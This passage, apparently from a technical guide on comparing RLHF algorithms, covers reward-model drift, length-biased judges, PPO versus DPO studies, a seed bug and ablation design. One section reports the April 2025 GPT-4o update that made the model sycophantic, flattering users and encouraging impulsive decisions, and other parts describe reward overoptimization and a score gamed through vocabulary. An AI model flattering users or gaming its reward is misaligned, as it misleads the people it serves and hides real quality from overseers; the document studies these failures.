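Gao and colleagues dealt with the zero point by subtracting the starting model's average from every score. In this example, that makes round 1 worth 2.0 points on the first reward model and 1.3 on the second, so the two still disagree about the size of the gain. (Gao and colleagues also rescaled their proxy models' scores so that the implied probabilities matched the gold model's preferences, which requires a shared set of labels.)

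Even this can fail if raters never compared some kinds of answers with each other. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe datasets in which raters compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Such data don't determine how far apart the two groups' scores should be, so each new reward model may learn a different gap. Suppose the second reward model scores refusals 2 points higher than the first did. Switching reward models then raises the average score by 0.6 points for a policy that refuses 30% of prompts, but by only 0.2 for one that refuses 10%.

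A simpler solution is to score every round's policy with the same reward model. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a "unified" reward model for this purpose, trained on equal amounts of preference data from all three rounds. But a reward model built from the same judgements as the reward models used in training may well share their blind spots. The researchers also collected ratings from people and from GPT-4.

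The meaning of the KL divergence may also change between rounds. In some methods that Wolf and colleagues tested, each round starts from the previous round's policy or a blend of earlier ones, and the penalty applies to the distance from that starting point. A KL divergence of 25 in the third round is then measured from a different model than the same value in the first. To compare the two rounds, a team has to measure both policies against one fixed reference model.

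Replacing the reward model between rounds can also produce a gain by itself. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.3, one round covering a distance of 10.3 gives a true reward of 3.1. Two rounds of 5.15 each, with a new reward model in between, give 2.6 each, or 5.2 in total. A team that also switched to a new algorithm for the second round might credit the algorithm with a gain that came from the new reward model.

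Real improvements are probably smaller than that. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a fixed gold reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third round. Training each new reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample. A fair test of a new algorithm in round three therefore needs a baseline trained in round three, with the same reward model and starting policy.

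### Length, style and the judge

In their final comparison, teams often report a win rate instead of reward scores. The win rate is how often a judge, either a person or a language model, prefers the new model's answer to the old model's. Both kinds of judge tend to favor longer answers, so a configuration can raise the win rate just by making the model write more.

Length bias often starts in the reward model. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn to use length as a sign of quality. Gao and colleagues point out that training then produces longer answers that aren't more informative. They had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. If the final judge likes length too, the extra length will raise the win rate anyway.

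A length-controlled win rate is an estimate of how often the new model would win if both answers were equally long. One way to calculate it is to fit a statistical model to the judge's choices:

ln(odds of a win) = s + c × L

L is how many hundreds of words longer the new model's answer is, c is the effect of length on the judge, and s is what remains of the new model's advantage. Suppose the new answers are 100 words longer on average, and the fit gives c = 0.5 and s = 0.1. For a typical pair, the log-odds of a win are 0.6, or a win rate of about 65%. With L set to zero, the log-odds are 0.1 and the win rate falls to about 52%.

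This correction treats length as pure bias, but an answer may be longer because it includes a step that the old model left out, in which case the correction removes a real improvement. It also needs pairs of answers of similar length, so if the new model's answers are nearly always much longer, the estimate at equal length is an extrapolation. And it doesn't correct for any other feature of style, such as formatting, a confident tone or flattery.

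*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but didn't reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Wording can distort an automatic score in the same way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an experiment by Wahi (2026) in which a prompt change raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score measured how well a model's explanations matched the expected ones. The model had picked up the expected vocabulary but identified defects no more precisely.

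Different judges can also disagree about the size of a gain. *Safe RLHF* reports results as Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. After three rounds of training, the model's helpfulness was 245 points above the original model's by GPT-4's judgements and 364 points above it by people's. On the usual Elo scale, these gains correspond to win rates of about 80% and 89%. For harmlessness, GPT-4's judgements gave the larger gain, 268 points compared with 238 from people. Both sets of judgements showed large improvements, so it is fairly safe to conclude that training helped. But disagreements this large could easily change which of two good models scores higher.

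### Choosing a model with the judge that reports the result

If a team picks its best checkpoint by win rate and then reports the same judge's win rate for it, the reported figure will tend to be too high because of the winner's curse. The judge's preferences also bias the win rate, and averaging over more comparisons doesn't remove that bias.

Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints from separate runs, and people would rate all of them equal to the baseline, a 50% win rate. With 500 prompts, chance gives the judge's win rates a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The checkpoints' responses also differ in length and style, and the judge's bias on these contributes a standard deviation of 2 points. The combined standard deviation is about 3 points, so the best of the 20 should score about 55.6%.

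Testing the winner on new prompts with the same judge removes the effect of luck but not of the judge's taste, and the expected win rate falls to 52.5%. With enough prompts, that result would be statistically significant and would hold up every time the team repeated the test, even though people see no improvement. The team could discover the mistake only by using a judge with different tastes.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) partly addresses this problem by reporting win rates from two judges: the preference model that labelled the training data, applied to held-out prompts, and GPT-4, applied to a different set of prompts. Agreement between them is better evidence than either win rate alone. But GPT-4 is a less independent judge if its verdicts influenced the settings. The researchers fixed one hyperparameter at 0.1 because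 the model trained with that value clearly beat the others. If that comparison used GPT-4's verdicts, the win rates GPT-4 later gave are slightly too favorable.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

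OpenAI published two accounts that week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

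Changes that pass separate tests could fail together. Suppose the main signal subtracts 1.0 point from the reward for a flattering answer, and each of two changes adds 0.6. With either change alone, flattery still lowers the reward by 0.4 points. With both, flattery raises it by 0.2, and training begins to encourage it.

Before launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test wasn't very independent of the training, because OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A model that had learned to get approval by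 flattering people would probably do well on such a test.

OpenAI called its explanation only an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The rollback is good evidence that the changes together were responsible, since the earlier version was more balanced, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Neither account describes training the model with one of them left out. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

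The earlier tests of individual changes couldn't settle the question either. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its deployment process at the time, so a change could look beneficial by itself while making the model more sycophantic. Even the three changes OpenAI named give eight possible combinations to train, and comparing them would have required a measure of sycophancy.

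## What controlled comparisons of RLHF algorithms found

Researchers who compare RLHF algorithms try to give every algorithm the same starting model, data and evaluation, to avoid mixing the effects of several changes, as happened with the GPT-4o update. They have still reached conflicting conclusions, particularly about PPO and DPO, and much of the conflict seems to come from settings that have little to do with either algorithm's main idea.

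### The details behind PPO

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's 2020 system for summarizing Reddit posts. It lists 25 details of the data, the reward model and the PPO training.

Some of these details look trivial but affect training. Many programs use the same marker for the end of an answer and for the padding that fills out short answers. Training ignores padding, and therefore the end marker too, so the model never learns to stop writing. Huang and colleagues also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. PPO compares each token's probability before and after an update, and dropout alone would change those probabilities.

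Reward whitening rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread. Models trained with it wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, but at any given length they did about as well as models trained without it. A team that dropped whitening while testing a new loss function could easily credit the new function with wins that came from longer summaries.

OpenAI had searched for a learning rate separately at each stage of training, but Huang and colleagues used 0.000003 throughout. They trained four seeds at each of three model sizes. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. At 1 billion parameters, two of the four PPO runs overoptimized the reward. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 judged their summaries better than the human ones less than 20% of the time. In some summaries,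 the words ran together without spaces.

### PPO, DPO and REINFORCE

In early 2024, DPO often did best on academic benchmarks, although ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to explain this discrepancy in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Part of their answer is theoretical and can be illustrated with a prompt that has three possible answers, A, B and C, and preference data that contain only one comparison, in which people prefer A to B.

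| Model | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One possible result of DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Result of PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a and b as the policy's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss in this case is:

log(1 + (b / a)^β)

The loss reaches its minimum when b is zero, whatever a is, so with a at 0.1, DPO can give the remaining 0.9 to an answer that nobody has rated. PPO can't do this if the reference model never gives that answer, because the KL penalty would be infinite. Real language models give every answer some probability, so in practice the penalty only discourages answers that the reference model rarely gives. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one unrated answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

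The rest of Xu and colleagues' explanation is about PPO's settings, three of which they found mattered most. The first is advantage normalization, which puts the advantages in each batch on a common scale. An answer's advantage is how much better it scored than expected. The second is a large batch, which averages each update over more answers. The third is a reference model that slowly follows the policy instead of staying fixed.

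PPO then beat DPO in all the paper's experiments, on dialogue and on programming. This suggests that PPO's earlier poor results were partly due to its setup. But a moving reference model also loosens the KL penalty, since the policy only has to stay close to a recent version of itself, and some of the gain may come from that.

A 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests, while AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters, solved 16.4%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PPO, because the two systems also started from different models.

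*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) argued that RLHF doesn't need all of PPO's components. PPO trains an extra network to predict the reward that an unfinished answer will earn, and limits how far each token's probability can move in one update. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, samples an answer and adjusts that answer's probability in proportion to its reward, usually after subtracting the expected reward. It uses neither the extra network nor the limit.

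RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, estimates an answer's expected reward by averaging the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the expected reward for the last is 2, the average of the other three, so its learning signal is 6 − 2 = 4. Ahmadian and colleagues found that REINFORCE and RLOO could outperform PPO. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) found Ahmadian's case persuasive but the hyperparameter search behind it somewhat limited.

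### Changing the data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied four parts of the process in turn. They always started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, and averaged its results on 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories.

| Change | Average before | Average after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference data for DPO, from the worst of 14 datasets to the best | 51.5 | 61.0 |
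| Algorithm, from DPO to PPO on the best dataset | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Reward model, from 13 to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| Training prompts, with more mathematics and coding | 62.8 | 62.4 |

"Unpacking DPO and PPO" reports that better data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, while PPO's advantage over DPO was at most 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general. Comparing 14 datasets but only two algorithms exaggerates the contrast a little, because the gap between the best and worst of 14 options tends to be about three times the gap between two, even if both sets are equally varied. But the best dataset raised the starting model's score from 56.8 to 61.0, and that 4.2-point gain is still several times the effect of the algorithm.

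PPO had the higher average score on all five datasets in the comparison, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. If the two algorithms were equally good, all five differences would favor the same one only one time in 16. PPO's average lead was 0.7 points, but it was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness.

PPO's average advantage of 0.7 points is small enough for minor training choices to matter. When Ivison and colleagues generated answers for 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, PPO training took 12 hours instead of 60, but the average score fell by 0.6 points. They also report two scores for what they describe as the same PPO setup, 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in an appendix. They don't explain the difference, but if it comes from rerunning the training, noise alone can change the score by almost as much as PPO's advantage.

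The two algorithms also got different amounts of tuning. DPO benefited from other people's searches, because its settings came from Zephyr and Tülu 2, whose developers Lambert credits with finding a better learning rate. Those settings had also worked well in pilot experiments. For PPO, the researchers ran a new search over several strengths of the KL penalty and found that the choice mattered.

Giving both methods the same compute would have favored DPO. PPO training took three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. If both ran on the same hardware, a team could do about nine DPO runs with the compute needed for one PPO run and its reward model.

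Improving one component didn't always improve the final model. A broader mix of training data raised the 13-billion-parameter reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the policy trained with the improved reward model averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 average of the policy trained with the original.

### Seventeen algorithms with a search for each

Spangher and colleagues gave every algorithm the same kind of search, trying three values for each of three hyperparameters, or 27 combinations per algorithm. Two of the hyperparameters were always the learning rate and KL penalty, and the third was specific to the algorithm. The study used more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips.

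The researchers trained models with 2 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and to give helpful and harmless answers. The reward for summaries came from either a learned reward model or a simple rule. For each algorithm, they picked the best run mainly by its reward and by how closely its text matched reference text. For the tasks with a learned reward model, they then used a larger model to judge the chosen run's answers to 200 prompts against the starting model's answers.

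| Algorithm | Win rate, summarization | Win rate, helpfulness and harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE, with expected reward subtracted | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

IPO is a variant of DPO that trains toward a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of always pushing them further apart. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled answers. KTO trains on answers individually rated good or bad rather than on pairs.

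With 200 prompts, a win rate of 69% has a standard error of 3.3 points, so GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summarization could easily be due to chance. IPO's drop from 69% to 51% is almost four standard errors, too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, yet the paper includes IPO among its "consistently top-performing" algorithms. Across all eighteen algorithms in the table of win rates (seventeen according to the text), the rank correlation between the two tasks is about 0.7, so the order is fairly stable, with a few large exceptions.

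These standard errors exclude training noise because the paper doesn't report variation across seeds. The judge is another weakness, since Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its errors were random, even a model that always gave the better answer would win only 70% of comparisons, yet GRPO won 75%. The difference could be chance, since it's only 1.5 standard errors. But the judge and the learned reward model both came from Google's Gemma family, so they may also have shared some preferences that GRPO optimized for.

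The searches were equal in size but not necessarily in quality. Most of the winning configurations used the lowest learning rate in the published grid, 0.0000001, so some algorithms might have done better at a still lower one. (Several winners used 0.0000005, which isn't one of the three listed values, so the actual search was apparently wider than the description.)

PPO did poorly here, unlike in the two studies that put it ahead of DPO, but both algorithms were set up somewhat differently. The search for PPO covered its learning rate, KL penalty and sampling temperature, but not the three settings that were key to PPO's performance in Xu and colleagues' study. DPO used new preferences collected during training instead of stored pairs, so it had one of PPO's main advantages, feedback on the model's own current answers.

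### Twenty versions of DPO with the same learning rate

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) took the opposite approach and fixed the learning rate at 0.000001 for every algorithm. It also kept the data, optimizer and code the same, and changed only what each algorithm required. It used about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The main test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

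In the largest experiment, Li trained plain DPO and 19 variants of it with five seeds each, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Plain DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

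With 19 comparisons at the usual threshold of 0.05, about one should look significant by chance. Li therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and gives 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than DPO at this threshold, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function is worth about one point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

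The results don't support a figure that small. For ORPO and DPO, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2.27² / 5 + 0.60² / 5) = 1.05 points

If this were the only comparison, ORPO's lead would have a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Allowing for 19 comparisons widens the interval to about −2 to 10 points, so the data are compatible with no gain or with a gain larger than many papers report.

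If a variant's scores vary as much as plain DPO's, it needs an observed lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, but with this much noise and such a strict threshold, the same chance would require roughly 150 seeds per version.

There is also a reason to think ORPO's advantage is real. Its loss combines preference learning with supervised fine-tuning on good answers. In a separate set of runs on the same model, supervised fine-tuning alone scored 54.4% and DPO scored 49.1%. ORPO's gain may therefore have come mostly from the supervised part of its loss, with the preference part contributing little.

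### When shared settings favor one loss function

Li fixed the learning rate and compared the loss functions in one configuration rather than at each one's best settings. Li used the variants' published defaults for other hyperparameters and argued that tuning was unlikely to change the conclusion, because even the top variant fell short of statistical significance. But that variant led by four points without any tuning, which is a good reason to tune it and check whether the conclusion holds.

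SimPO shows how little it can mean to give two methods the same setting. Li's main comparison used β = 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, but they use β differently. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, while SimPO averages them. SimPO also subtracts a target margin, which Li set at 0.5:

β × (average log-probability of preferred answer − average log-probability of rejected answer) − 0.5

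To reach the target, the two averages must differ by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, so the typical token in the preferred answer has to be about 150 times as likely as the typical token in the rejected one. In DPO, which compares each probability with the reference model's, a 100-token answer needs a difference of only 0.05 per token to produce a term of the same size, which means making each token about 5% more likely. SimPO's 11.5-point deficit is real at these settings, but it may be a poor guide to how SimPO performs after tuning.

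The data also limit how far the results apply to RLHF. Li generated the preference pairs by having the models answer GSM8K's training problems, with no human raters. The comparison therefore measures how well models learn to solve mathematics problems from pairs of solutions, and it might not reveal a loss function's advantage in handling inconsistent human judgements.

Other tests of the 1.5-billion-parameter models showed hardly any differences. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, five algorithms scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, more than the gap between first and last, so the scores are almost no evidence of how the algorithms rank on MATH. That includes SimPO's move from last to second, which is why Li describes the ranking as inverted.

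### A software fault that removed the differences between seeds

Li originally trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model using DPO with three seeds and got exactly 51.18% each time, because all three runs produced the same model. The program never passed the seed to DistributedSampler, the PyTorch tool that decides the order of the training examples, so the tool used its default seed of zero in every run. The initial weights didn't vary either, because each run started from an already trained model.

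The fault gave supervised fine-tuning and the methods that learn from stored preference pairs a standard deviation of zero, which readers might have mistaken for remarkable stability. The reinforcement learning runs still varied.

After fixing the program, Li retrained five methods with three working seeds each. DPO's average fell from 51.2% to 49.1%, and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. The order of the methods stayed the same. DPO, IPO and KTO had been within 1.2 points of each other, which fits the claim that the choice of loss function changes the score by about one point. In the corrected runs they spanned 3.2 points, with IPO ahead of DPO as in the larger experiment.

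It isn't clear whether the fault also affected the experiment with 20 versions. An appendix reports that 12 of them ended training with identical losses for all five seeds, and links this to the same fault. Identical losses would normally mean identical models, which should give identical answers under Li's evaluation settings. Yet the reported standard deviation is at least 0.6 points for every version. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, so the p-values should be read with some caution.

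### Rankings that change with model size

In Li's study, the best methods for small models were among the worst for larger ones. The table below uses the corrected runs of models with 1.5 billion parameters. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible scoring also accepts one found elsewhere in the model's output.

| Method | 1.5 billion, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, flexible |
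| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

With strict scoring, SimPO moves from last among the smaller models to first among the larger ones, while supervised fine-tuning moves from first to last. SimPO's win depends on the scoring rule, since it ranks fourth among the larger models with flexible scoring. Supervised fine-tuning drops under either rule. It leads DPO by about 5 points at the smaller size and trails it by 4.7 at the larger size even with flexible scoring.

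All the 7-billion-parameter results predate the seed fix, so each is effectively a single run. Training noise could account for some of the gaps. When Li retrained a 3-billion-parameter model using DPO with two working seeds, the runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

The larger models also used a different training method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li trained 3-billion-parameter models with and without it and found little difference. But strict scoring at that size mostly measured formatting. The untrained model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. Supervised fine-tuning raised the strict score by 7.3 points, to 18.0%, but lowered the flexible score by 18.6 points, to 44.3%.

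The reversal could also be partly an interaction between the method and the fixed learning rate. The best rate can change with model size, and LoRA often needs a higher one than ordinary training. Supervised fine-tuning improved the 7-billion-parameter model by only 0.6 points under strict scoring, possibly because a rate of 0.000001 was too low for it. Li recommends testing algorithms at the model size a team plans to deploy, which is sensible whatever caused the reversal.

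Li also ranks model size as the most powerful choice, with an effect of about 50 points. Most of that difference existed before post-training, when the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models scored 31.2% and 75.8%. This is a reason to start from a better model if possible, but it isn't a gain from post-training.

### Separate searches and repeated seeds

The two large studies have complementary weaknesses. Spangher and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately, so their results are closer to a comparison of each method at its best, but they can't show whether a winning run would win again if repeated. Li repeated runs with different seeds, which shows how much the results vary, but only at one learning rate.

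The two studies agree that clear improvements on DPO are hard to find among closely related methods. In the first, no other method that learns directly from preferences had a higher win rate than DPO on either task when the larger model judged them. In the second, none passed the corrected threshold. Both also found that a method's rank can change a lot with other factors, such as the task in one study and the model size or scoring rule in the other.

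The studies' results differ for some individual methods. KTO trailed DPO by 10 to 12 points of win rate in the first study but led it by 0.7 points of accuracy in the second. The studies used different models, data, tuning and evaluation, and the first used the online version of DPO, so it's impossible to tell which of these differences matters.

Online reinforcement learning did well in both, but its advantage over DPO was much clearer on mathematics. Li's main version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 8.9 points above DPO. Each run also used over eight times as much GPU time as a DPO run, enough to test eight DPO configurations. The loss function mattered a great deal within this family. The GSPO version scored 39.6%, although it was evaluated after only one of the three planned passes through the data, and the CISPO version collapsed to 5.2%.

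A study of small models could combine both designs with little compute. It could try 27 configurations for each of the 20 versions of DPO, then retrain each winner with five new seeds, for a total of 640 runs. At about 20 minutes per run, training would take about 210 GPU hours, less than Li's whole study used. With 7-billion-parameter models, where a run takes about six hours, the same design would take about 3,800 GPU hours.

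## Ablations: testing each change separately

Comparing two whole algorithms, such as PPO and DPO, doesn't show which component made one score higher than the other. To find out, researchers run ablations, in which they remove or replace one component, train the model again and compare the scores. They can do this in several ways, which can give quite different results for the same changes.

### Adding, removing and combining changes

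Suppose a team has made five changes to its training setup. It could use any of these designs:

| Design | Versions to train | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add each change alone to the old setup | 6 | What the change does without the other four |
| Remove each change alone from the final setup (leave-one-out) | 6 | What the change does with the other four in place |
| Add the changes one after another | 6 | What each change does on top of the earlier ones |
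| Train every combination (factorial) | 32 | All of the above, and every interaction |

In the example of the 4.0-point gain, the new method adds 1.0 point to the old configuration but 1.5 points to the new one. In a write-up that lists improvements step by step, the gain listed for each change therefore depends on the order of the steps, which may just be the order in which people had the ideas.

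One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members:

credit for a change = average over all orders of (score just after adding it − score just before)

Two changes can be added in only two orders. Averaged over both, the method gets (1.0 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.25 points and the configuration gets (3.0 + 2.5) / 2 = 2.75. These averages add up to the full 4.0 points, as do the effects in either order. When each change is tested separately, the effects may not add up to the total. Adding each one alone gives 1.0 + 2.5 = 3.5 points, and removing each one alone gives 1.5 + 3.0 = 4.5.

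However, no experiment produces a difference of 1.25 points, because each test uses one configuration or the other. The average is a rule for sharing credit, and it can hide what a team needs to know. In the invented cases below, two changes together raise a score from 60 to 64.

| | Changes that need each other | Changes that do the same job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First change only | 60 | 64 |
| Second change only | 60 | 64 |
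| Both changes | 64 | 64 |
| Effect of adding either one alone | 0 | 4 |
| Effect of removing either one | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 2 | 2 |

The two columns have the same Shapley values, but the team must keep both changes in the first case and can drop one in the second. The first column also shows why adding changes one at a time can miss a good combination. The second shows why leave-one-out results can make every part of a successful setup look useless.

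A factorial design reveals both problems and uses its runs efficiently. With three seeds for each of the 32 combinations, 48 runs include a given change and 48 don't. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimated average effect of that change has a standard error of √(4/48 + 4/48) = 0.41 points. With leave-one-out, the same 96 runs would give 16 runs for each version and a standard error of 0.71. But the factorial estimate is an average over 16 combinations of the other changes, most of which the team would never use.

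### Ablation paths

Configurations found by automatic tuning often differ from the defaults in dozens of settings, far too many for a factorial design. In *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, Fawcett and Hoos developed an automated technique for finding which differences matter most. They developed it for programs that solve hard computational problems, but it applies to any tuned system.

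*Facilitating Database Tuning with Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2021) describes the procedure, which starts from the default configuration and lists every setting that differs in the tuned one. It tries each change separately, keeps the one that gives the best score, and repeats this with the remaining changes until it reaches the tuned configuration. It ranks the settings in the order it adopted them. For ten settings, this means testing 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 configurations besides the default, whereas a factorial design has 1,024.

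The path is built by choosing the best next change at each step, so it can give odd results when settings depend on each other. For example, a larger batch size may help only with a higher learning rate, and the tuned configuration may change both along with the data mixture.

| Step | Setting adopted | Score | Apparent effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | None | 60.0 | |
| 1 | Data mixture | 61.0 | +1.0 |
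| 2 | Learning rate | 60.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Batch size | 64.0 | +3.5 |

At the second step, the larger batch size alone would have lowered the score to 60.2, so the learning rate change comes first in the path. The batch size is then credited with a gain that needed both changes. A reader who treats the table as a list of independent effects would mistakenly want to undo the learning rate change.

Noise also tends to inflate the measured gains, because picking the top score at every step favors settings that scored well partly by luck (the winner's curse). *Facilitating Database Tuning with Hyper-Parameter Optimization* averages each setting's rank over the paths to many good configurations, which reduces the influence of any one path. Rerunning each chosen step with new seeds would address the noise more directly.

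Predicting the scores takes less computation than measuring them with new runs. In *Efficient Parameter Importance Analysis via Ablation with Surrogates*, Biedenkapp, Lindauer and colleagues (2017) predicted them with regression models fitted to the results already collected during tuning. This made the analysis between 33 and 14,727 times faster on several kinds of solver.

The predictions may be poor for configurations unlike any in the data. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one language model to predict how much a proposed training change would help, and trained another to make proposals that the first rated highly. When the predictor relied only on a fixed set of past experiments, its rankings of new proposals eventually became worse than random. Running some of the top-rated proposals and adding their real results to the predictor's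 data largely prevented this. Training against a predictor is a harsher test than following an ablation path, but this finding is still a good reason to check the important steps with real runs.

### Removing a part from a setup tuned around it

Leave-one-out results are biased too, because a team has usually tuned the learning rate, batch size and other settings with every change in place before it runs them. When it removes one change, the score falls both because the change is gone and because the remaining settings no longer fit as well. In the 4.0-point example, removing the method lowers the score by 1.5 points in the new configuration, but by only 0.8 if the team then searches for settings that suit the old method.

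The direction of the error is predictable if the full setup is already at its best. Retuning can only improve the reduced version, apart from noise, so:

loss without retuning ≥ loss after retuning

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a similar overstatement when they replaced several components at once. They measured improvements by compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of 2× means that the new version reaches the same loss with half the compute. Starting from a small modern Transformer language model, they replaced one component at a time with an older version. If the effects were independent, the gains from four of these components would multiply to 3.55×. When they replaced all four together, they measured a gain of only 1.33×.

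Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the old engine doesn't work with the other parts, so someone testing it would overestimate how much engines have improved. This is a hypothesis they didn't test separately. The size of the gap is also uncertain. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, but comparing individual training curves gives 2.7×, which is much closer to 3.55×.

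They did test three or more learning rates for each replacement, so tuning that one setting didn't remove the problem. Other settings can matter as much. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) re-examined training a language model on synthetic patterns before ordinary text. With the original setup, they reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They then reduced the spread of the random initial values of the model's word representations. Both versions improved, but the one without synthetic training improved more, which closed the gap.

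The original measurement was correct for the original initialization. It became misleading only when people treated it as the value of synthetic training in general.

### What retuning costs

Suppose the team wants to try ten configurations for every version in its ablation, with three seeds for each configuration.

| Design | Versions | Runs without retuning | Runs with retuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
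| Leave-one-out, five changes | 6 | 18 | 180 |
| Factorial, five changes | 32 | 96 | 960 |

Lin and colleagues estimate that training a 486-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 GPU. At that rate, the retuned leave-one-out design would take 8,100 GPU hours and the factorial design 43,200. Their cost estimate implies about $14 per GPU hour, so the two designs would cost roughly $110,000 and $600,000, for a model that is tiny by current standards.

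The team can save more than half of this by trying each configuration with one seed and then training only the winner with three new seeds. That takes 13 runs for each version, or 78 for leave-one-out and 416 for the factorial design. Because the final scores come from new runs, they are also free of the winner's curse from the search, unless the team has overfitted its development set. But a search with one seed for each configuration is more likely to pick the wrong winner.

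A team can also train only half of the combinations. With five changes, it can train the 16 combinations that include an odd number of the changes and still estimate every average effect and every interaction between two changes, as long as interactions among three or more changes are small enough to ignore. With full retuning, this design takes 480 runs.

If even that takes too much compute, it makes sense to retune only when the result could change a decision. If removing a component doesn't hurt performance even without retuning, the component probably isn't needed, since retuning would only make the version without it look better. Retuning matters more for a component that seems valuable, because some of its apparent value may come from settings chosen to suit it.

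### Why PPO beat its predecessor

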